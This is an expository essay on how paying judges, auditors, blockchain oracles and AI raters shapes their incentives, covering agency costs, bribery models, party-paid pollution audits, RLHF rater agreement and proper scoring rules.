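# Paying Reviewers and Oracles for Judgements: Incentive Design and Corruption Risk

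## What is bought when a judgement is paid for

Courts, regulators, scientific journals, betting markets and AI developers rely on people to make judgements that others act on. Some of these people are salaried, some charge a fee and some are unpaid. Users can seldom check a judgement without redoing the work, so its quality depends heavily on what the person making it stands to gain by being careful and honest. Pay is one incentive that a court, regulator or company can change directly.

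In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, certain plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. An outside auditor visits in each of three seasons, takes samples and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that an audit often cost less than the sampling it was meant to include, which suggests that auditors never took some of the readings. The regulator could not tell from the report alone whether a figure had been measured or invented. A journal editor has much the same difficulty with a referee's report, as does an official with an evaluator's finding that an AI system meets a safety standard.

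Economists call services of this kind credence goods. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define them as services where the expert seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and can use that knowledge to serve the customer or to cheat him. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that the customer often still doesn't know what he needed after using the service. For example, a motorist can hear that the rattle has gone and still not know whether the car needed the new part.

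The motorist wants his diagnosis to be right because he will use it himself. The Gujarat plant pays for a finding that the regulator will use, and a false certificate may serve the plant better than a true one, so it may be buying little more than a signature.

### Examiners, principals and agents

A *judgement*, or verdict, is a reported finding on a disputed or uncertain matter that others act on. An *adjudicator*, such as a judge or an arbitrator, gives a verdict that binds the parties to a dispute. A *reviewer* assesses a work, a firm or a system without deciding a dispute. Auditors, journal referees and people who grade AI systems' answers are all reviewers.

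An *oracle* is a person, group or program whose report is taken as fact by people or programs that cannot check it themselves. The modern use of the word comes from blockchain finance, where "smart contracts" (programs that move money automatically once a condition holds) have no access to the outside world. A contract that holds bets on an election, for example, needs an oracle to supply the result. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2023) says that such systems use oracles to import real-world data, and that a more centralised oracle may be more efficient but puts a trusted party into a system whose designers wanted to do without one.

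The general theory of such arrangements comes from the study of companies. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people, the *principal*, engage another, the *agent*, to perform a service that involves some delegated authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. *Agency cost* is the sum of three things:

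- what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent (monitoring);
- what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct (bonding);
- what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones (the residual loss).

In the pollution case, the regulator's inspections are a monitoring cost. An auditor who puts up a deposit, forfeited if a reading proves false, incurs a bonding cost. The residual loss is the harm from false readings that still get through. Jensen and Meckling hold that it is generally impossible to reduce the total of these three costs to zero, which matters when judging any payment scheme. A regulator could re-measure every plant, but it would then pay for each audit twice and no longer need the auditors.

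The principal is less obvious. It is fairly clear for a salaried judge, whom *The Behavior of Federal Judges* treats as an employee with the government as principal. But an arbitrator serves two parties who want opposite results, and a Gujarat auditor must report truthfully to the regulator but is paid by the plant under audit.

### Four questions about any paid verdict

A self-interested examiner's behaviour depends largely on who pays, who chooses the examiner, what triggers the payment, and whether anyone ever learns the truth.

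An examiner is *party-paid* if the money comes from someone the verdict can help or hurt. Other sources of money include general taxation, a central pool that all firms pay into, and a buyer who wants the information for its own use.

Party payment is much less dangerous if both sides must agree on the examiner. In *Adjudication as a Private Good*, Landes and Posner (1978) imagine a pure market in which disputants hire a judge they both find acceptable. A judge known for partiality would get no cases, because one side would always refuse. The plant alone hires its auditor, so no other party can veto the choice. But when both sides must agree, a party who expects to lose before any fair judge can reject name after name, and bad faith is hard to prove. Parties to a contract can solve this by agreeing on an arbitrator in advance, but the victim of a road accident has no earlier contract with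 the driver. Random assignment removes the need to agree, but as Landes and Posner observe, even an incompetent judge can then count on an income.

Payment may depend on time, volume, the direction of the verdict, its accuracy, or its agreement with other people's verdicts. Pay for time is a salary or an hourly wage. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's report that people who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, or $21 for the more specialised "super raters". *Volume pay* is a price per case or item, whichever way the verdict goes. It is common on the online marketplaces described in Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, where employers post small tasks with a price for each completion.

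Paying by the case gives the examiner a reason to want more cases. English judges took part of their income from litigants' fees until 1825, and Adam Smith, in a passage Klerman quotes, credited this arrangement with making the courts quick and impartial. But Landes and Posner warn that a judge paid by the case may write confusing opinions that lead to further disputes. A very similar problem arose in UMA, a blockchain oracle that settles disputed facts by a *token-weighted vote*, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. UMA's first version issued a fixed reward for each vote, and OpenZeppelin (2022), a firm that audits such code, noted that this gave malicious actors an incentive to flood the system with needless votes. The second version issues rewards per unit of time instead.

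*Outcome-contingent pay* depends on which way the verdict goes, though few contracts make this explicit. Pay for accuracy, unlike pay for agreement, requires a later fact to compare with the verdict. Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, voters earn a basic return based on how many tokens they lock up ("stake") and for how long, regardless of how they vote. Those who vote incorrectly or miss a vote lose 0.1% of their stake (ten tokens out of 10,000), which goes to those who voted correctly. According to UMA's *FAQs*, the correct option is the one that gathers at least 65% of the staked tokens, and there is no single source of truth.

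Payers also combine triggers for payment. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, measured how long people take to do the same tasks. Among annotators whose work passed a quality check, the top quarter received one and a half times the base daily salary, in a scheme meant to reward speed. Work that failed at first earned a task score of zero, even if the annotator later fixed it. The annotators produced finished office files, which give a checker much more to examine than a bare verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does.

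Judgements differ in whether anyone later learns the truth. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow, but a ruling on whether a builder broke a contract may never be. Landes and Posner considered paying judges for their real product, which they took to be proper conduct in society at large. This would require putting a monetary value on compliance with the law and then measuring each judge's contribution to it, a problem they called intractable. In many other cases someone could establish the truth at a cost, as when a regulator sends a second team to inspect a plant.

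| Examiner | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What triggers payment | Is the truth learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried judge | Taxpayers | The state appoints; the court assigns cases | Time | Rarely; an appeal gives a second opinion |
| Commercial arbitrator | The parties | The parties, by agreement or by an agreed method | A fee for the work on the case | Rarely |
| Party-paid auditor | The firm under audit | The same firm | A fee per audit; future business may depend on the verdict | Sometimes, by re-inspection or after a failure |
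| Journal reviewer | Usually nobody | The journal's editor | Usually no payment | Slowly, through later research, and often never |
| Token voter (UMA) | The protocol, through new tokens, and voters who erred or stayed away | Anyone who stakes tokens | Time and stake, plus agreement with the majority | The rules count the majority's answer as correct |
| AI rater | The AI developer, often through a contractor | The developer or contractor | Hours or completed items | Seldom; on questions of value there may be no fact to learn |

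The auditor in the table receives a flat fee under the contract, whatever the readings. But the plant decides whom to hire next year, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. Volume pay can therefore work as outcome-contingent pay. The other rows may involve similar incentives, since a salaried judge may hope for promotion and an unpaid referee may want the editor's goodwill.

### Idleness, slant and bribery

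An examiner may make too little effort, favour one side, or sell the verdict. Payment can cause or cure each of these failures, and each needs a different remedy.

When careful and careless work earn the same, people are likely to put in too little effort. An auditor whose fee does not cover laboratory tests will skip them. A higher fee can cover the tests, but the auditor can still skip them and keep the money, so the payer also needs a way to detect this.

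An examiner can do all the work and still reach a slanted verdict by settling each doubt in the client's favour, perhaps without realising it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try. If that is right, threats of punishment will do little, because the auditor believes the report, and cutting the auditor's tie to the client is the better remedy.

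A bribe is a payment for a particular verdict, outside the official terms. Even an examiner whose official pay raises no concerns, such as a judge on a state salary, can be bribed. One old remedy is to pay examiners well above the market rate so that they have more to lose if dismissed, but this depends on a real chance of being caught. Duflo and colleagues point to a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the probability of an audit was reasonably high. An auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss could also demand money from it to withhold a bad report, which is one reason to fix the fee as well as the assignment.

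These failures are hard to tell apart in the data. The Gujarat auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, which could result from laziness, loyalty to the client or a bribe. Even a lazy auditor who stays at home must write down a number, and the safest choice is one that causes no trouble for anyone.

### Measuring quality without an answer key

Researchers need a way to measure the quality of verdicts before they can say that one way of paying yields better verdicts than another. The most direct is the *back-check*, in which someone independent repeats some of the judgements. In Gujarat, a separate technical agency visited a sample of plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. But if the auditors' figures are lower on average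 than the agency's across many plants, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Nobody can re-measure a legal ruling in that way. The nearest equivalent is reversal on appeal, which has two known defects. Losing parties decide which cases to appeal, so the appeals are not a fair sample. The reversal rate also measures how often higher judges disagree with a judge, and the higher judges can themselves be wrong.

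Expert rating is slower and more expensive. *OSReward* (2026) tested automated graders of computer-using AI agents, which required trustworthy judgements of what the agents had done. Three annotators from a team of six graduate students independently judged each recorded attempt and wrote down their reasons. Three experienced researchers reviewed the disagreements. The labelling and re-checking took roughly 800 hours. Because the researchers mainly reviewed cases where the annotators disagreed, an error that all three annotators shared could still go unnoticed.

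Agreement among examiners is the cheapest measure and the easiest to misread. It matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which developers train AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers have not settled how much weight to give it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who used agreement to select their raters, with Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who did not and hoped instead for a "wisdom of the crowd". The choice depends on what a rating is. A rater who persistently disagrees with the others is probably unreliable if they are all reporting a fact, but if they are giving their own values, that rater may be the only one who represents many people outside the group.

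Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result, whatever the reason for their inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret much of the inconsistency as a sign that people were answering without holding a real opinion.

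High agreement does not protect against a shared error either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that raters' psychological state, and therefore their working conditions, biases their ratings. Developers usually test a reward model, the program that learns to predict human ratings, against ratings held back from training. If the same pool of raters produced both the training and test ratings, both sets carry the same bias and the test cannot reveal it. This would be true of any bias the pool shares, even if the hypothesis about psychological state is wrong.

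### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can predict what a self-interested examiner would do under given terms, and so reveal a flaw before anyone signs a contract, but it leaves the size of the effect in practice unknown. Court records cover real judges and real stakes over long periods, but reforms of pay seldom came alone. Landes and Posner note that the end of litigants' fees in England coincided with more regular reporting of judicial opinions, so either change could explain any later improvement in judging. Experiments address this problem by assigning payment terms at random, but they can still leave it unclear why a reform worked. The reform in Gujarat was a package that changed who assigned the auditors, who paid them, how often anyone checked their readings and, later, what they earned for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes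 by experiment, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors or countries. Observation of live systems, such as token votes and the rating of AI answers, shows how people respond to real money under the actual rules, but usually with no comparison group and often with no independent record of the right answer.

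## The agency-cost case against letting the parties pay the judge

Judges in most modern courts take no money from the people whose cases they hear. The economic case for that rule draws heavily on Landes and Posner's "Adjudication as a Private Good", which Wagner calls seminal in *The Dispute Resolution Market*. Landes and Posner asked whether people could buy and sell judging like any other service, and their answer depends on what a judge produces.

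Landes and Posner argue that a court can settle the dispute in front of it and, where judges publish reasons that later courts follow, also make a rule for strangers who later have similar disputes. English and American appeal judges do both, whereas a jury only settles disputes and a legislature only makes rules. The litigants want their dispute settled and may willingly pay for that, but the rule mostly helps people who have paid nothing.

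### A judge both sides must accept

When both sides must accept the judge, a judge known for partiality gets less work. Payment by the parties does no harm here, because neither party alone can bring the judge more of it. If the plaintiff alone picks the judge, a judge whom plaintiffs think well of gets more cases, whatever defendants think.

Many arbitrations use a compromise in which each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Landes and Posner report that students of arbitration dislike it, because a party who fears a fair hearing can tell his own appointee to block every impartial candidate. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, avoids this deadlock by sending both sides the same list of names. Each side strikes out the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the staff appoint the candidate with the best combined ranking.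 A party can't block the appointment by striking out every name, because that leaves the choice to the opponent.

The Yurok of California, who had no government, had a similar safeguard. Each litigant hired two to four "crossers", who gathered the evidence and together set the damages. The litigants paid them in shell money. A crosser could not be related to the litigant who hired him and had to live in a different community. Landes and Posner infer that these rules made it hard to appoint a friend, but the rules would not have stopped a litigant from bribing a stranger.

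The argument assumes that both sides can recognise a biased judge. That is plausible for two merchants in the same trade. But a company that arbitrates a thousand disputes a year learns how each arbitrator tends to rule, while a customer who signs its standard contract will probably arbitrate only once. The customer can veto an arbitrator but doesn't know which ones to reject. The company therefore comes close to choosing the arbitrator alone, even though the choice looks joint, and the arbitrator's future work depends on the company.

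### Judges who make rules and earn by the case

Mutual consent works less well for making rules. Landes and Posner suppose that the best rule for sonic booms makes the aircraft's owner pay for all the damage. A private judge known to apply that rule would never hear a sonic-boom case, because the owner would refuse to appear. Under any precise rule, one side knows in advance that it will lose, so even impartial judges who need both sides' consent will tend to prefer vague standards that give each side a chance of winning, which may leave the law unclear.

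Paying judges a fee for each case does more harm when their rulings bind later courts, because they can then increase the demand for judging. Besides writing confusing opinions, they can create meritless rights that let new classes of people sue, which brings in new fees. They can also discourage ways of settling matters out of court. For example, many contracts fix the damages for a breach in advance so that the parties don't have to argue over the amount. If judges refuse to enforce these clauses, those disputes return to court and generate more fees.

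This temptation is weaker when more judges share the extra work. If a muddled opinion causes fifty new lawsuits and a hundred judges divide them evenly, the judge who wrote it can expect to hear an average of half a case. But a legal system needs a single highest court to keep its rules consistent, and if that court were paid per case, it would earn fees from all the extra cases its unclear opinions caused. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes a similar point about law enforcement: a monopoly enforcer rewarded for each offence detected foresees that strong deterrence will cut its revenue, so intensive monitoring may be impossible to sustain.

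English judges, who for centuries were paid from litigants' fees, provide some ambiguous evidence. They would not order a party to honour a promise to arbitrate, and critics accused them of protecting their income from a competitor. Landes and Posner raise the economic objection that judges could have enforced these promises and charged enough for doing so to take arbitration's profits for themselves. They answer that the judges seem to have had little control over fees, so suppressing the competitor was their next best option. But they also discuss a 1930 case in which the United States Supreme Court, whose judges were salaried, struck down an arbitration scheme run by film producers. If salaried judges were hostile to private arbitration too, fees may not explain the English judges' hostility.

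Commercial arbitrators have always charged fees, and Landes and Posner think that this makes economic sense. Outside trade associations and similar bodies, arbitrators generally write no opinions, and no higher panel hears appeals from their decisions. They apply law made by courts and legislatures, so they cannot create future disputes by issuing unclear rulings. The arbitrator also usually receives the same fee whoever wins. A defendant who loses typically pays all of it, and the two sides split it if the defendant wins.

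Parties have kept paying for arbitration, although a judge would have cost them much less because, as Ware (2013) points out in *Is Adjudication a Public Good?*, taxes heavily subsidise the courts. The American Arbitration Association received 707 commercial cases in 1959 and 4,093 in 1976, excluding insurance. Landes and Posner estimate that contract cases in the federal courts grew at about the same rate, but they put little weight on the comparison because it leaves out arbitrations conducted by other bodies. The continued demand for arbitration suggests only that people who signed arbitration clauses did not come to regard arbitrators as corrupt, and it does not prove that the awards were right.

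### Courts that compete for plaintiffs

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith took a much kinder view of judges who live on fees. He credited fees with making the English courts quick and impartial, and described how the courts competed for business. The Court of King's Bench, set up for criminal trials, took on civil suits by letting the plaintiff pretend that the defendant had committed a trespass. The Court of Exchequer, set up to collect the king's revenue, took on private debts by letting the plaintiff claim that he could not pay the king until the defendant paid him. When tenants wrongly evicted by their landlords began going to the Court of Chancery, the courts of law are said to have invented the writ of ejectment, a stronger remedy, to win them back.

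Landes and Posner agree that the courts competed but think the competition would favour plaintiffs. Plaintiffs choose where to sue, so judges who live on fees have a reason to offer whatever plaintiffs like, whether or not it is good law. Smith's own description is consistent with this reading, because he praises each judge for trying to give "the speediest and most effectual remedy", which is what a plaintiff wants. A defendant who has done nothing wrong would rather have a careful hearing. Letting defendants refuse the plaintiff's court would not work, because a guilty defendant would refuse every court.

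The danger is smaller where the parties expect to deal with each other again. The English royal courts gradually took over the business of medieval merchants' own courts. Landes and Posner argue that the royal courts could not have won this business by favouring plaintiffs, because merchants would have stopped trading with anyone who sued in a biased court.

Landes and Posner's analysis predicted that the fee-earning English courts would blatantly favour plaintiffs, but they knew of no evidence that the courts had done so, and they left the puzzle to later research. Klerman opens an article by setting this puzzle beside Smith's praise of the rivalry between those courts.

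### What it takes to refuse a bribe

A judge can also take money outside the official fees. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, analysed how a government could set wages that lead an official to refuse. Let b be the bribe and p the chance that someone catches an official who takes it. Let V be the value of keeping the post, meaning everything it will pay beyond what the official could earn elsewhere. If dismissal is the only punishment, an official who cares only about money refuses when

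p × V ≥ b

Deterring a bribe of 50,000 with a 20% chance of being caught therefore requires a post worth 250,000 more than the alternative. Ignoring interest, a salary premium of 25,000 a year for ten years would be enough. If the government also confiscates the bribe from officials it catches, an official keeps it 80% of the time, and the post needs to be worth only 200,000 more than the alternative.

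V falls as retirement approaches, because the official has fewer years of extra pay left to lose. In the final period of Becker and Stigler's two-period model, pay must exceed the outside wage by b divided by p, or 250,000 in this example, because the official has no later income to lose. The prospect of that sum also deters bribes in the earlier period, so the government can hold back most of the premium until the end, like a pension that officials forfeit on dismissal. The government can recover the premium by charging an entrance fee for the job, which in Jensen and Meckling's terms is a bond that the official posts for good conduct.

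Becker and Stigler also proposed letting enforcers join victims in claiming compensation. An inspector who receives a share of the penalty has less reason to accept a small bribe to keep quiet. The same arrangement would undermine a judge's impartiality, since a judge with a share of the damages gains whenever the defendant loses.

### The cost of losing a client

In Becker and Stigler's model, an official works for an employer who wants honesty and fires officials who take bribes. When a firm hires its own auditor each year, the auditor works for a client who may want the opposite. The more the job is worth, the more reason the auditor has to please that client.

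Suppose a client pays an auditor 100,000 a year, and an adverse verdict lowers the chance that the client renews for the next five years by 40 percentage points. An auditor who reports a violation then loses 0.4 × 500,000 = 200,000 on average. This loss takes the place of the bribe b in the inequality, even though nobody has offered one. If an independent team back-checks one verdict in ten and always detects a false one, the penalty for a false report must be at least 200,000 / 0.1 = 2,000,000, or twenty years' fees from this client.

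The calculation treats the whole fee as profit. If only 30% of it is profit, honesty costs the judge 60,000 and the penalty can fall to 600,000. Raising the fee makes the problem worse, because the judge has more to lose by being honest. Increasing back-checks to half of all verdicts would cut the required penalty from 2,000,000 to 400,000.

In theory, a regulator could save money by checking very few firms and imposing ruinous penalties on those it catches. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why firms spend heavily on detecting employee theft and fraud instead of taking this approach. The explanations they find most plausible are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. A simpler obstacle is that small audit firms could not pay a penalty of 2,000,000 and would go bankrupt instead.

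Concern for reputation might keep an auditor honest even when the penalty is too small to do so. An auditor with twenty clients on these terms has business worth 10,000,000 over five years. If exposure in one case would drive them all away, a 10% chance of exposure carries an expected loss of 1,000,000, five times the cost of honesty. But clients will leave only if they want a strict auditor or if someone they depend on insists on one. Clients who prefer a lenient auditor might see the scandal as a reason to stay. The same doubt applies to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies whose bonds they rate.

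### Contracts written for bribable judges

Corrupt judging also affects people who never go to court, because they decide what to put in a contract by guessing how a judge would enforce it. Bond (2009), in *Contracting in the Presence of Judicial Agency*, models this decision. One person wants another to do a job well, but the worker would gain by doing it badly. Their contract makes the worker better off by a stated sum if the work is good. If they go to court, the judge can see whether the work was good, but both sides may secretly pay the judge. The judge keeps all the money and leans towards whoever pays more, but gives the side in the right an advantage, because a wrong ruling troubles the judge's conscience and may harm the judge's career.

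When little is at stake, a false ruling costs more to buy than it is worth, so neither side pays the judge and the side in the right wins. When the stakes are higher, both sides may pay. The side in the right then gains less than the contract promised, even if it wins, because it had to pay the judge.

An invented example shows how this weakens a contract. Suppose the scruples and risks involved in bribing a judge take 40,000 to overcome for half of the judges and 200,000 for the other half, and a payment from the honest side carries another 10,000 in such costs. In Bond's equilibrium, a worker who comes before a corrupt judge is then only 30,000 better off for having done the job well rather than badly, whatever the contract's terms. If the job needs a real incentive of 60,000, a contract that promises 60,000 delivers only 45,000 on average. To deliver 60,000, the parties have to promise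 90,000, and they lose the other 30,000 to bribes and the costs that go with them. No promise can deliver more than about 115,000, because stakes above 200,000 make the second group of judges corrupt too.

When judges can be bribed, the parties who still sign a contract need higher stated stakes than honest courts would require. Others leave out the clauses involving the most money, or do not contract at all, and the work they would have done together is lost. Bond points out that a country with very bribable judges may have little bribery, because people have stopped bringing judges anything worth a bribe.

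Bond supports his assumption about judges with World Bank surveys of firms in 22 countries that were moving from planned to market economies. On average, 18% of the firms said that the purchase of court decisions significantly affected them. In Azerbaijan the figure was 44% for criminal courts and 40% for commercial ones. The surveys support the claim that firms worry about bribed judges, but they do not show that firms wrote fewer or weaker contracts as a result, and Bond does not test whether they did.

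In his model, bribery is lowest if only the worker may appeal. An employer in the wrong then has no reason to buy the first ruling, because the worker would take the case to a second judge. Many countries have a similar rule in criminal law, where a prosecutor cannot appeal an acquittal. The model also applies to spending on lawyers if a more expensive lawyer improves the chance of winning a bad case, and parties could still buy a verdict this way if they were banned from paying the judge.

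### Which payments the argument rules out

Both sides pay the judge in Landes and Posner's market and in Bond's court. The market yields impartial judges because the arbitrator's fee is the same whoever wins. In Bond's court, the parties secretly bid against each other for the ruling. Payments from opposing parties therefore do not ensure impartiality if they depend on the verdict.

The argument therefore rules out pay that depends on the outcome, whoever provides it, including the state. Smith describes how early European rulers treated justice as a source of revenue. A person found guilty owed the king a payment, which gave the court a strong reason to find guilt. The judges whom Henry II of England sent around the country were in effect collecting his income, so they were not impartial even though no litigant had hired them.

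It also rules out a flat fee when the side that pays it also decides whether to rehire the examiner, as the renewal example shows, and volume pay when one side chooses where the case goes. The standard example of the second problem is plaintiffs choosing among fee-earning courts. Some treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before arbitrators but don't let the government bring one, so arbitrators who are paid by the case have a reason to keep arbitration attractive to investors.

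Several kinds of party payment are compatible with the agency-cost argument. Two sides with equal knowledge can agree on an arbitrator in advance and share a fixed fee. Litigants can pay filing fees to a court that gives its judges a salary and assigns cases itself. A firm can pay the full cost of its own audit if someone else chooses the auditor, sets the fee and decides on renewal. Paying examiners by volume and assigning cases at random gives them no reason to favour either side, but it still rewards haste and, where they can create more cases, needless work.

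### Pooled fees and idle judges

Smith thought that fees could support judges safely, though he recognized that the older system of gifts had led to abuses. He wrote that someone who came to court with a large present was likely to get more than justice, and that judges delayed cases so that the present would be repeated. Governments found it easier to abolish the presents than to regulate them. But Smith thought regulation would work once the judges, rather than an all-powerful king, gained from the fees.

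Under his scheme the law fixes the fees precisely. The parties pay the full fee to a cashier at a set stage of the case, and the cashier divides it among the judges in known proportions only after they have decided. In a court with many judges, each one's share depends on the hours and days spent on the case. A rich litigant cannot pay extra, and a judge gains nothing by waiting for a second gift. Since no judge is paid until the case is over, the court has a reason to finish it.

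Smith's example was the French parlements, which were courts of law. A judge at Toulouse had a net salary of 150 livres a year, about what a footman earned, and made the rest of his living from fees distributed according to diligence. Smith reports that nobody seemed to have suspected these courts of corruption, though he grants that they were perhaps not very convenient in other ways. This is one writer's report of the courts' reputation, which is weaker evidence than a record of how the judges ruled.

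The scheme does not tie a judge's pay to the verdict, but it pays by the hour, which gives the judge a reason to prolong hearings. Smith himself describes a similar problem. Courts across Europe paid attorneys and clerks by the page, and when the courts fixed the number of lines on a page and words in a line, the clerks padded the text. Pooling fees also fits badly with the rivalry between courts that Smith admired. If plaintiffs can choose the court, all the judges who share its pool gain from attracting them, so pooled fees are safest where courts do not compete.

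Smith accepted these risks because he feared that a flat salary would remove a reason to work, even though it also removes the reason to slant a verdict. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* notes that he wanted teachers to depend on students' fees for the same reason, since fixed pay that ignores merit encourages shirking. Landes and Posner reply that judges on salaries may find writing precedents rewarding in itself. That may well be true of a supreme court judge, but it is less plausible that an auditor would find taking two hundred meter readings rewarding.

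Still, deterring idleness should usually take a smaller penalty than deterring bias. Suppose a salaried auditor can save 2,000 worth of effort by skipping a set of tests, and a back-check would catch this one time in ten. By Becker and Stigler's inequality, the auditor will keep working if the post is worth 20,000 more than the alternative. The auditor who feared losing a client needed a penalty a hundred times as large at the same rate of checking, because a client is worth far more than the effort saved by skipping tests. Where events later reveal the truth, the payer can also reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest estimate earns the most on average. This motivates the examiner to work without creating a reason to favour either side.

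## Paying for accuracy when the truth comes out later

Suppose a reviewer must state the probability that a new system will run for a year without a serious fault, and the payer will know the answer when the year ends. The payer could use the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It pays

100 × (1 − (y − x)²)

where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the system runs without a fault and 0 if it fails. A reviewer who believes the probability is 70% can expect the following:

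| Stated probability | Pay if no fault | Pay if fault | Average pay at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Honesty pays best here, and the same is true of any other belief. If the reviewer believes p and states y, the average payment works out as

100 × (1 − p(1 − p)) − 100 × (y − p)²

The reviewer's report affects only the last term, which is a loss that disappears when y equals p.

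*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) calls a payment rule strictly proper if an honest report earns more on average than any other report. Infinitely many rules meet this definition. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which always pays $5. Lying earns no more than honesty under this rule, but nobody has a reason to be accurate.

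The calculation assumes that the reviewer cares only about average pay. A cautious reviewer may say 50% to get a certain 75 rather than gamble between 91 and 51. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adjusts the payments so that honesty is still best for someone who dislikes risk. Another solution is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, since anyone who wants the prize will want more tickets.

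### The price of care

A strictly proper rule gives reviewers an incentive to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may be careless guesses. Suppose a reviewer who glances at a case gives the correct verdict 70% of the time, and one who studies it is correct 90% of the time. Studying the case takes time and effort that the reviewer values at 20. A flat fee is the same either way, so a reviewer motivated only by money will glance. If a correct verdict earns a bonus B, the reviewer's expected gain is 0.9B − 20 from studying and 0.7B from glancing. Studying is worthwhile only if 0.2B is at least 20, so the bonus must be at least 100.

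The payer then spends 90 on average to obtain care that costs 20, because the bonus also rewards verdicts that reviewers would have got right at a glance. A lower basic fee can offset some of this expense, if reviewers will accept it. If the truth comes out in only one case in ten, the bonus in those cases must be 1,000 to keep the same incentive.

The quadratic rule costs more than the plain bonus to get the same care. A reviewer who is 70% sure expects to earn 79, and one who is 90% sure expects 91. The gain of 12 does not cover the 20 that the extra care costs, so this reviewer will honestly report a 70% guess. To cover that cost, the payer would have to raise the maximum payment from 100 to about 167. The plain bonus needs a maximum of only 100 because it pays the same for choosing the right side whether the reviewer says 80% or 90%.

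*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that the best rule for buying effort on a single question is similar, in that the reviewer in effect chooses between two bets. When the reviewer has to assess several aspects of a case, averaging a separate score for each is far from the best scheme, and it works better to score only the aspect where the reviewer expects to do best. The quadratic rule is more useful when the payer does not know what a reviewer could learn. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal under certain conditions. Its example is a teacher who wants students of differing ability to grade assignments carefully.

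Motivating careful work also takes a larger budget when that work often fails to reveal the answer. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and effort costing c reveals the answer with probability p, the smallest budget that will motivate the effort is 2c/p, according to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022). Effort costing 20 needs a budget of 100 if it succeeds four times in ten, and 400 if it succeeds one time in ten. The payer may not know the cost or the probability. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a payer who never learns what information the experts could have obtained or what it cost them. They look for the payment scheme with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what a fully informed payer could achieve.

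### A prize for the best judge

Witkowski and colleagues note that payment by proper scoring rule is rare outside laboratories. Organisers usually run contests instead, partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay out. Netflix, for example, offered $1,000,000 to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films. An employer who promotes the most accurate reviewer of the year is also running a contest.

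Honesty can be a poor strategy for contestants because they care about beating their rivals. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens. This raises her chance of the prize from 20% to 80% and lowers her average score under the quadratic rule by only 2.25 points.

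*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care both about their score and about doing better than a rival. It finds that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the Kaggle website to predict college basketball results, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. His predictions were therefore not designed for accuracy alone, and he spent effort on modelling his rivals that he could have spent on predicting the games.

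*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that, however many events a contest has, the best forecaster may gain by reporting more moderate beliefs than they hold to protect a likely win. Forecasters had long believed that enough events would make honesty the best strategy. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about the events and about each other's skill, which may well be true of many real contests.

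Exaggeration does not always harm the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they point out that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average, and those methods can use honest reports.

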